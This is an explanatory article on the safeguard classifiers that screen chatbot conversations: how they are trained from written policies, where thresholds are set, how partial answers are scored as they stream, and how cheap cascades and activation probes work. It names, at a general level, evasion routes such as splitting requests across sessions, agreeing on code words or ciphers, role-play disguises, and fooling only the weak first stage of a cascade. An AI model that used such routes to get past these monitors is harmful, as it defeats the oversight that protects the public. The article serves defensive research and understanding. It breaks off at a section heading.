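# Safeguard classifiers built into AI products, and how outsiders can test them

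## What is a safeguard classifier, and what is it meant to stop?

A safeguard classifier is an AI system that scores people's conversations with a language model, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, so that the company running the product can stop the dangerous ones. It takes in the text of a conversation (or, in some designs, the language model's internal activity) and outputs a number for how likely the conversation is to contain prohibited material. The product compares that number with a cut-off to decide whether to intervene. The language model being monitored is called the guarded model.

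Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding wordings, called jailbreaks, that get the model to answer anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of classifiers that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, built to catch jailbreaks aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Coverage has since grown. According to the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on Anthropic's Claude Fable models cover offensive hacking, much of professional biology, some of the engineering behind frontier language models, and attempts to make the model reveal its reasoning. Some checks address concerns other than mass harm. For example, a classifier enforces the restriction in Anthropic's commercial terms on using its models to develop competing ones. OpenAI, the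 maker of ChatGPT, runs its misuse classifiers in two domains, one covering biology and chemistry and the other cybersecurity, according to the safety document for its GPT-6 Astra model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Within a domain, the line between requests to block and requests to allow is seldom obvious. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups. Writing ransomware is prohibited. Developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) is high-risk dual use, because professional testers and criminals both do it every day, and the classifiers aim to block it. Scanning publicly reachable systems is low-risk dual use, which the classifiers often allow but also often block. Debugging is benign, so blocking it is a mistake.

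### The path of one request

Suppose a pharmacology student asks a chatbot how nerve agents affect the body. An input classifier scores the request before the guarded model starts to answer. On the Fable models, the classifier checks everything the model takes in, including attached files, web search results and stored memory, so it can flag a harmless question because of a document that comes with it. In this example the score is low, so the guarded model begins to write.

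Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most products show each token as soon as the model produces it. The product therefore has to check the answer while the model is still writing it. In Sharma and colleagues' design, an output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the product stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. A student would see all of an answer that only explains which enzyme a nerve agent disables, but if the answer went on to describe how to make the agent, the estimate would rise and the product would stop the answer partway through.

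An exchange classifier scores the answer together with the request. This helps when an answer looks innocent by itself because the user and the model have agreed on code words. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI pauses the streamed answer at the first warning sign while a second system examines the content, then resumes or blocks the answer.

The product can deliver the answer, block it, or fall back by passing the flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic uses a fallback for most flagged requests to Fable 5. A block can come before the answer starts or partway through it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of instructions, tells programmers to discard a partial answer.

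A safeguard depends on ordinary software as well as on the classifier. In the tests that Sharma and colleagues ran, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through to the user after the classifier had flagged the harmful text. This made it seem that one participant had beaten the system outright.

### Refusals, classifiers and account review

The classifier works alongside two other defences, and reports of "jailbroken" models often mix up the three. A trained refusal comes from the guarded model itself, which developers have adjusted until it tends to decline certain requests. Account review happens afterwards, when automated systems and sometimes people look over what a user has done across many conversations. The classifier is separate from the guarded model and acts during the conversation.

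The difference between a model's own refusals and separate classifiers mattered in June 2026, when an AI researcher posted what looked like a jailbreak of the newly released Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the method got the model to continue past its own conversational refusals but did not affect the independent classifiers. The distinction is sound, though it comes from the company that makes the product. Someone who talks a model out of refusing has defeated one defence, but only a test with a truly dangerous request can show whether the classifiers would have stopped it.

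*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own summary of its research, reports one measurement of how much protection classifiers add. Researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and sent them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers. The model alone refused 14% of them, and with classifiers more than 95% were refused. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 14% reflects a hard test rather than everyday use. Trained refusals have also improved greatly since. On a fixed set of adversarial prompts about severe biological risks, with the production classifiers switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%, against 10.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison favors the newer model because OpenAI had its attacking systems write the prompts to beat earlier models.

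Account review can catch misuse that neither of the others can. A patient user can split a harmful project into pieces that each look acceptable and spread them over several sessions or accounts, so that no single exchange deserves a high score. OpenAI reviews accounts more closely when they pass set risk levels, and may restrict or ban them. At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic for that model and others of similar ability for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that run across many requests.

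Developers stack these defences because each one fails sometimes. Sharma and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research, in which every slice has holes but few of them line up across a stack. If the AI model fails to refuse one attack in ten, a classifier also misses one in ten, and the misses are independent, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. But if the same attacks get past both, the second layer adds nothing and one in ten still gets through.

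Whether layered safeguards fail independently is an empirical question, but the field has mostly assumed the answer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reviews earlier work on combined defences and finds that researchers argued for independent failures because the mechanisms looked different, without estimating how often they fail together. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, with the stated aim of making the two less correlated. Separate training makes shared blind spots less likely but cannot rule them out, since both layers may lack examples of the same new trick.

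### The threshold and its two errors

The threshold is the score above which the classifier flags a conversation. Wherever the developer sets it, the classifier will flag some harmless requests or answers (false positives) and miss some harmful ones (false negatives, or missed attacks). Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also annoys more innocent users. This table uses invented counts for a product that handles 100,000 harmless conversations and 100 attacks.

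| Threshold | Harmless conversations flagged (of 100,000) | Attacks missed (of 100) | Harmless share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 30 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 10 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 2 | 95% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 stops eight more attacks but causes 1,800 more interruptions for people who did nothing wrong. The last column reflects how rare attacks are. If nearly all conversations are harmless, most of the ones that even a fairly accurate classifier flags will be harmless too, which is one reason a flag alone is poor grounds for banning someone.

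The right threshold depends on how bad a miss would be. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in which the company sets its classifiers to fire on requests it knows are probably benign, so that an attack has to look very clearly safe to get through. At the launch of Fable 5, the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a narrower system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first figure counts sessions with any flag and the second counts harmless queries refused, but the gap gives an idea of how much more broadly the Fable 5 classifiers fired.

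A developer can also improve the classifier itself, which may reduce both kinds of error. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked. By August 2026, Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define prohibited material and retrained the classifier on them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% as a result. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly go through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not. The 85% figure covers only interruptions. For missed attacks, Anthropic gave a less precise assurance that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content.

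With any safeguard classifier, false positives are easier to measure than missed attacks. Users complain about false positives, and a developer can count them in a sample of flagged conversations. Missed attacks aren't flagged, so somebody has to attack the system on purpose to estimate how many there are.

### Why universal jailbreaks are the main worry

With enough attempts, somebody will get one bad answer out of almost any model. Developers worry more about the universal jailbreak, which Sharma and colleagues define as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. It turns the guarded model, in effect, into one with no safeguards. (Testers disagree about how many questions a technique must open to earn the name.)

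According to Sharma and colleagues, a person without training would need three things from a model to build, say, a chemical weapon. The answers must be reliable, because a non-expert cannot tell a correct procedure from a plausible wrong one. The model must help with the vast majority of the separate questions that come up. Its help must also be more detailed and specific than general textbook knowledge. OpenAI reasons similarly about biological weapons. It is less concerned about one response that slips past one layer of safeguards, since an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps.

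Suppose a project has ten necessary steps, and a jailbreak gets a usable answer to any given step 60% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so a jailbreak that looks alarming on single questions would almost never complete the project. At 95% per step, the chance rises to about 60%.

The first calculation depends heavily on the assumption that success on one question is independent of success on the others. Suppose instead that 60 out of 100 jailbreak techniques work on every question and the other 40 work on none. The average success rate per question is still 60%, but an attacker who picks a technique at random completes the whole project 60% of the time, about a hundred times as often as the first calculation suggests. The average success rate per question therefore can't be used to distinguish this case, where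 universal jailbreaks exist, from the independent one.

The calculation also assumes one try per step. With three independent tries, the chance of success rises to about 94% for each step and about 52% for all ten. An attacker who sees a block can easily try again, although each block may leave a trace for account review. Retrying is much harder after a fluent wrong answer, because a non-expert has no way of knowing that another try is needed. An attacker may also complete some steps using a library or another company's model, reducing the number that depend on this model from ten to, say, seven.

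The three conditions describe a novice and apply less strictly to other attackers. A trained biologist who is stuck on one step needs only one good answer and can check it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked most of biology instead of only bioweapons questions. It said it no longer trusted the narrower block, partly because of its concern about well-resourced actors. The argument is also weaker in cybersecurity, where one working exploit against widely used software can do great damage by itself. Accordingly, although OpenAI prioritizes reusable attacks, it also tracks failures on single tasks that enable an important step.

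Anthropic says that stopping every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. OpenAI also expects some to exist for any model of this type, and wants finding one to take considerable time and effort. A test of such a safeguard therefore has to measure both whether an attack succeeds and how much effort it takes.

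### Who does the testing

Four kinds of people run these tests, under very different conditions. The developer's own staff see the most. Much of OpenAI's internal red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses) drew on the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which customers cannot see.

Developers also pay outsiders to test their safeguards, either under contract or according to their results. OpenAI had four private red-teaming firms attack GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. Anthropic invited 405 people to the bug bounty that Sharma and colleagues describe, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

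Government institutes form a third group. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested the safeguards on Fable 5.

Last, anyone with an account can test the public product. These testers don't need permission and have no obligation to report favourably on the developer, but they see only the answers and block notices that every customer sees. Unlike invited testers, they also risk losing their accounts, because account review is meant to catch repeated attempts to draw out dangerous material.

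## How does a written policy become a trained classifier?

Anthropic's safeguard classifiers follow a training method that Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025, with some details withheld for security. The method starts with a constitution, which is a plain-language list of prohibited and permitted content. A language model uses the list to generate many labelled example conversations. The researchers then fine-tune another language model, which means training it further, on these examples so that it can tell the two kinds of conversation apart. Developers don't have to collect real requests for chemical weapons, and they can cover a new danger by editing the list and repeating the process.

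### The two lists

The constitution for chemical weapons prohibits help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, or with getting around the controls on buying these chemicals. The permitted side is much longer. It includes harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of cooking, harmless subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening, and even harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing and fake IDs. This classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons, so it should let a request for a phishing email through and leave the guarded model to refuse it.

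Some permitted entries, such as "purification of natural gas" and "accessing a college laboratory", share words with prohibited ones. Without examples like these, a classifier could learn to flag the word "purification" wherever it appears.

The constitution's entries include explaining high-school chemistry, which it permits, and acquiring restricted chemicals, which it prohibits. Training on permitted examples spares innocent users from interruptions and also helps the classifier catch attacks, because a developer can lower the threshold only as far as false positives allow. For example, a classifier that was not trained on school chemistry labelled harmless might score a typical homework question at 0.6. The developer then has to set the threshold above 0.6, and a disguised attempt to acquire a restricted chemical that scores 0.5 gets through. If training on permitted examples brings the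 homework question's score down to 0.1, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.3, and the classifier catches the same attempt.

Sharma and colleagues tested this by training classifiers with and without the examples from the permitted list, using the same pool of ordinary harmless conversations each time. Including the permitted examples improved robustness by over 40%. Leaving out any one group of permitted entries (harmless chemistry, harmless other subjects, or harmful other subjects) also made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier.

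*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, describes an input classifier that anyone can download, built on the same idea but with a much more detailed list. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and each harmful one has a benign twin that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose. Arson, for example, is paired with fire investigation. Of the roughly 1.26 million examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a prohibited subject, and 17% are everyday requests. The developers separate the two harmless groups because they correct different mistakes. The close examples stop the classifier from flagging a lesson on chemical safety, and the everyday ones stop it from flagging an innocent message with odd formatting.

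The smaller of the two HaloGuard models had an average F1 score of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best rival open classifier. Some of the rivals are many times larger. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. The rivals also differ from HaloGuard in their underlying models and training data, so the lead does not show how much the twins contributed.

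### Generating the examples

Sharma and colleagues turn each entry into examples using a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The model might write a student's question about why acids react with metals for the permitted entry, and a request to buy a restricted chemical without the usual checks for the prohibited one. It then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each request, so that the output classifier learns to judge what an answer contains as well as its subject. A harmless answer to the second request might explain which licence the law requires.

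An ordinary chatbot would be a poor choice for generating the training data. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which presents open-source software for generating this kind of data, explains that a model asked for "unsafe" examples tends to produce ones that reflect its own safety training instead of the policy. Many of these examples are benign, and a classifier trained to treat them as harmful will flag too much.

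Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse. If a refusal stays in the data with a "harmful" label, the classifier may learn to associate polite refusals with harmful content. Sharma and colleagues therefore use another language model to find and remove refusals. Refusals are harder to catch in languages other than English. The HaloGuard developers once asked a model to translate a prompt into Swahili, and it refused in Swahili. Their filter looked for English phrases, so the refusal entered the training data as if it were a harmless user request.

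A generator can also mislabel examples or keep producing the same few typical cases. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) treats these as the two main weaknesses of purely synthetic training. For variety, its method has a model list the ways cases can differ and then write borderline examples for each. To check a label, one model argues for it before a panel of other models, and the example stays only if the whole panel comes to agree. Examples that fail are rewritten, and discarded if they keep failing.

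Mazza and Levi tested the method on rules for business chatbots and AI assistants. These rules cover much less dangerous subjects than weapons but are just as specific. For a rule about customers who repeat themselves, a small OpenAI model judged 52% of human-curated cases correctly when given only the written rule, and 96% after training. The test sets were small, with 112 to 200 human-curated cases per rule. On three of the four rules, the trained model scored 5 to 11 points higher on machine-written cases than on human-curated ones. Untrained models showed the same gap on two of those rules, which suggests that machine-written cases are often easier. Developers who test a classifier mainly on generated attacks may therefore overestimate its accuracy.

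### Adding disguises and ordinary conversations

The examples so far are plain requests and answers, but attackers disguise their requests. The next step is augmentation, which changes an example's form but keeps its meaning. Sharma and colleagues translate and paraphrase the examples, vary the standing instructions before the conversation, rewrite requests in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine these changes. The request for a restricted chemical might be translated into French or placed inside a role-play, with its label unchanged. The homework question can be changed in similar ways and keep its harmless label.

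Harmless training prompts need to be translated and disguised in the same ways as harmful ones. In an early version of *HaloGuard 1.0*, the developers translated only the harmful prompts. The classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as suspicious, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers fixed this by translating both kinds of prompt. They also apply role-play framings and unusual formats to both, so that the classifier can't predict the label from the disguise alone.

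Sharma and colleagues can also add attacks written by a model. They give a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and have it plan a long conversation in stages, then write out each stage. Many of these attacks got a harmful answer that had little to do with the original question, and training on them made the classifier worse, so the team kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the plain question. They balanced these with a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together made up less than 2% of the training examples.

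The evidence on whether this step helps is mixed. The step improved the prototype that outsiders attacked in 2024 and 2025, but the team left it out of the later chemical-weapons version because the harmless questions were so close to the prohibited categories that the two became hard to tell apart.

The last part of the training data is a set of ordinary harmless requests, which Anthropic obtained from contractors rather than from its users' conversations. Most users will never mention chemistry, and the classifier also has to learn not to flag their requests.

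### Training the two classifiers

Both classifiers start as language models trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Sharma and colleagues also tried starting from a finished Claude model and a helpful-only one, but the model without assistant training gave the best results. A model that has already learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful, for instance, may have trouble with a policy that covers only chemical weapons.

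The team frames the input classifier's task as text completion. They place the conversation inside a text that explains the task and stops just before the verdict, and the classifier predicts whether the next words will call the conversation harmful. The classifier also learns to flag any attempt to set up a private code with the guarded model, because the output classifier in this design never sees the request and might not recognise a coded answer. It would therefore flag even a homework question if the student asked for the reply in a homemade cipher.

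The output classifier works differently because it has to give a new score after every token. The researchers add a value head, a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at each token into a probability between 0 and 1. Sentence completion was somewhat more accurate for outputs too, but the team chose the value head because it made it simpler to check answers as they stream.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

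Each training answer has one label for the whole text: y = 1 if it is harmful and y = 0 if it is harmless. The output classifier has to predict that label from every prefix, meaning the answer up to some token. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises this loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are:

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, pₖ), summed over k = 1, 2, …, T

Here pₖ is the predicted probability, after k tokens, that the complete answer is harmful. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln(pₖ) for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − pₖ) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than an uncertain one. L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token of the text. Including it guards against overfitting by continuing to train the classifier on ordinary language prediction while it learns to classify, and λ sets the weight of this term.

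The running maximum, which is the value head's highest score up to token k, is a better choice for pₖ than the simplest option, the score at token k alone. In a live product, one high score is enough to stop the answer, and later low scores cannot undo that.

Suppose a student asks for help with a school experiment and the answer includes the words "Next, purify the copper sulfate". In this example, each word is one token, the threshold is 0.6, and the scores are invented.

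| Token | Score | Running maximum | Loss using the score | Loss using the running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next, | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| purify | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| the | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| copper | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 1.20 |
| sulfate | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Total | | | 2.58 | 4.87 |

The classifier has learned to associate "purify" with the prohibited list, so its score jumps at that word. Two words later, the text shows that the chemical is ordinary and the score falls, but the product has already stopped the answer at "purify". If training uses the plain scores, the later drop reduces the loss to 2.58. If it uses the running maximum, the score stays at its peak and the loss is 4.87. The higher loss makes training correct the early false alarm more strongly.

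The running maximum has a drawback. In the example, the losses at the last four tokens all depend on the score for "purify", so the scores for "the", "copper" and "sulfate" teach the classifier nothing. Early in training, when the scores are still close to random, this can make learning unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore blend the two:

pₖ = (1 − ω) · current score + ω · running maximum

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. When ω is 0.5, the prediction at "sulfate" is halfway between 0.05 and 0.70, or 0.375.

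A second difficulty is that a harmful and a harmless answer can begin with the same words. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 follow-up from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues point out that the standard loss pushes the score for such a shared opening towards 0.5, although the opening is innocent. That score correctly forecasts how the answer will turn out if half of the training examples with that opening become harmful, but in real traffic hardly any will. For a newer and much smaller type of classifier, the team gives most of the weight in the loss to the tokens with the highest scores. The classifier can then give the shared opening a low score with almost no increase in the loss, and raise the score once the harmful part begins.

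*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) changes the labels instead. For each prefix of an answer, four language models write four continuations each, and a separate safety classifier scores all 16. The average score becomes the prefix's training target. An opening like "The" gets a low target even if the original answer turned out to be harmful, because most continuations are harmless.

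Kavumba and colleagues tested their largest classifier on 813 harmful answers. It flagged 92.6% by the end of the sentence where the harm began and missed 4.9% entirely. A competing classifier, trained to detect the point where a text has already become harmful, flagged 89.9% by then and missed 7.9%. They did not compare their method with the running maximum, so it is unclear which of those two is better.

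A streaming classifier also has to act early enough. Sharma and colleagues cut off the answers to 10,000 attacks at the point where the output classifier would have stopped them, then checked what the user would already have seen. The classifier stopped the answer too late in 1.17% of attempts.

### Setting the thresholds

After training, the developer has to choose a threshold for each classifier. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within set limits. They measured false positives on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse.

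The classifiers could raise the refusal rate above that of the unguarded model by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench. Their false positive rate on single WildChat questions could not exceed 5%. In the 2026 follow-up, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat.

These limits protect the average user better than they protect chemists. If few WildChat conversations are about chemistry, a classifier could flag a sizable share of chemistry homework questions and still stay within the limits.

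### Results of the automated tests

With thresholds set this way, classifiers fine-tuned from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the share of jailbreak attempts blocked rose from 14% to more than 95%. The attempts all targeted ten questions about chemical weapons, and Sharma and colleagues discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. To check whether the classifiers had merely memorised the jailbreak techniques used in training, they set aside 5,681 attempts that used other techniques, and the classifiers blocked more than 95% of these too. No single technique in the test got answers to all ten questions.

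The result is somewhat better than it would be against new attackers, for two reasons. The team chose the thresholds using the same attacks it tested on, although tuning two numbers on thousands of attacks probably changes the result only slightly. More importantly, the same researchers assembled both the training disguises and the unfamiliar ones, so the test provides little evidence about tricks they would not have thought of.

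The classifiers also raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Sharma and colleagues note in Anthropic's summary of the research that this rise was not statistically significant. The rise was much larger in WildChat conversations about chemistry, where Claude alone refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one.

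Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors on advanced chemistry mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding, because larger classifiers made fewer such errors while catching the same share of attacks. The permitted list may also have contributed, because most of its chemistry entries concern school, household or general industrial topics.

Running the classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to computing costs. Inputs averaged about 19,000 tokens and answers about 600, so nearly all of the extra cost came from reading inputs. The team also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the classifier, with written instructions and no fine-tuning. Every version cost more, caught fewer attacks and refused more ordinary users than the trained classifiers did.

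In a separate comparison, Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer adds by running a random 10% of the prompts from their human red-teaming programme against different combinations of defences.

| Defences in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Trained refusals | about 14% |
| Trained refusals and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusals, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

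In this table, 14% of attacks succeeded against the model's own refusals, whereas in the automated test those refusals blocked 14%. The results differ so much because the automated test kept only prompts that worked on an undefended model. The human attackers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers, and most of their prompts no longer produced a harmful answer from any model. That left the layers only about 16 working attacks in every 100 to stop. The classifiers in this comparison were an early version that refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, far too much for a real product. A later version, trained on the same policy with the improved method, refused about 1.7% and let through even fewer of these attacks, though nobody had designed the attacks to beat it.

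Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of augmentation each raised the share of attacks caught at a fixed rate of false positives. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on attacks disguised in unfamiliar ways. A developer can therefore make a classifier more robust by using more computing power, but this won't make it catch a danger that is missing from the policy.

### Harms nobody listed and disguises nobody generated

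A classifier trained this way learns about harm only from its policy and the examples a model generates from that policy. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) examined a demonstration version of Anthropic's 2025 system and found that this version refused too many harmless questions about chemical synthesis but gave essentially no protection in some other domains.

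The clearest measurements of such gaps come from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs for its customers. Sangfor retrains the classifier on synthetic data whenever a new kind of threat gets past it. The first version had no training on requests that help people gamble, and it caught only 43% of them. When requests used an unfamiliar style of role-play, it caught 97% of the harmful ones but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones.

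Training on other threats did little to close these gaps. The classifier's F1 score on gambling was 52 at first and 60 after three rounds of retraining on other problems. A round that targeted gambling then raised it to 98.6. For a type of political misinformation that the original training had also left out, one targeted round raised the score from about 25 to 99. These results come from the company's own test sets, but in both cases the classifier learned the new harm quickly only after someone had described it.

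Disguises can carry over somewhat better. After training on its own examples of three new attack styles, the Sangfor classifier scored between 92 and 97 on versions of the same styles that the team had reproduced from academic papers. Entirely new attacks are harder. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared open classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that the researchers had written. The best performer on the public prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% to 33.8% on the new ones, and every other classifier also got worse. The new prompts may have been harder, or the classifiers may have seen some of the public ones in training. Either way, a high score on published attacks is weak evidence of how well a classifier will handle new ones.

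Retraining can be fast once someone has noticed a gap. Ming and colleagues report that each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, and that retraining dealt with 14 of 15 new threats over two months. The exception was an attack in a language with little available training text. The models that generate Sangfor's examples were weak in that language and produced poor synthetic data, so the company's security staff had to take over after two failed rounds.

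## How does a classifier run on every conversation at a bearable cost?

Anthropic's first published classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model, mostly because a second model had to read every long input again. A company can cut that cost by sending only a few conversations to an expensive classifier, or by reusing computations that the guarded model has already done. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes a system that does both and adds only about 1% to the cost, although the team's first change made the classifier more expensive.

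### Judging the answer together with the request

Separate input and output classifiers can miss an attack that divides the harmful meaning between the request and the answer, so that neither looks dangerous alone. The team therefore replaced them with one exchange classifier. It first scores the request by itself, then scores the answer in small batches of tokens as the guarded model writes it, taking the request into account each time.

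A language model can keep the intermediate results for text it has already processed, so the exchange classifier doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch. Each new batch takes little more computation than its new tokens require. The team's ordinary input classifiers worked well as exchange classifiers once they also received the answer, so the team didn't need a new kind of training.

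In the older pair, the input classifier was built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and the output classifier on a smaller model. The exchange classifier uses the Haiku-sized model for both inputs and outputs. This raised the cost by 50%, but human attackers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt.

### Screening with a cheap classifier first

To reduce the computing required, the team built a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The developer can set a low threshold at the first stage because a flag there leads only to a second check. False positives at the first stage use some computing time but don't interrupt anyone.

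In the first version, the second stage was a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first stage was an internal model about a third of its size. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives a formula for the cost of such a system:

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

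Here f is the share of harmless traffic that goes on to the second stage. Harmful traffic is too rare to affect the total. If running the second stage on everything would cost 1, the cascade costs 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so halving the number of escalations would only cut the total to 0.38. Any large further saving had to come from a cheaper first stage.

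The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from ordinary engineering. Updating the second-stage classifier cut compute threefold by itself, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for everything else, including the cascade design.

The second stage of a cascade never receives an attack that the first stage scores as harmless, so Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker may only have to fool the weaker model. The later team set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, but that doesn't guarantee it will flag as large a share of new attacks.

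### Replacing the first stage with a probe

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which encode what the model has computed about the text so far. The model normally uses these numbers to choose the next token and then discards them. A probe is a very small classifier that takes the activations as input. Because the language model has already processed the text, the probe only has to do some multiplication and addition.

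After token t, the probability that the exchange is harmful is:

pₜ = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

ψₜ is the list of activations at that token, with all the layers joined end to end. W contains one learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. This gives a raw score called a logit, written z below. The function σ (the sigmoid) turns the logit into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50%, 3 becomes about 95% and −3 becomes about 5%. Training adjusts only W and b and leaves the guarded model unchanged.

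Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate the cost with Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They take it to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate text classifier needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. By the same rule, the guarded model needs about 54 billion. The separate classifier would therefore add about 15% to the computation for each token, while the probe would add less than a thousandth of 1%. Doubling the assumed number of layers would barely affect the comparison.

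#### Averaging over 16 tokens

A single word can produce a high score by accident, and one high score is enough to stop an answer. During training, the team therefore averages the logit over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one word in a harmless chemistry lesson gets a logit of 10 and the 15 tokens before it get −4 each. On its own, that word's logit would mean a probability of harm above 99.99%. The average over all 16 tokens is about −3.1, which means a probability of about 4%. A harmful passage should keep producing high scores, so its average will still rise.

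The live product uses an exponential moving average, in which each new score has a fixed weight and older scores count for less over time. This works much the same way, but the system stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

#### Weighting the loss

The probe's loss gives most of its weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so that the innocent opening of a harmful answer can keep a low score. The formula is:

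L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The second sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly high scores dominate, and the team set it to 1.

For example, if an exchange has only three scored positions, with averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. The table compares the resulting loss with a plain average over the three positions.

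| Weighting | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if the exchange is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.70 | 1.03 |
| Softmax | 0.06 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe's low scores were correct until the harmful part began. Equal weighting would still penalise them, while softmax weighting hardly does. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end would have blocked a harmless answer, and the loss is about three times as large with softmax weighting as with equal weighting.

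#### How well the probe works alone

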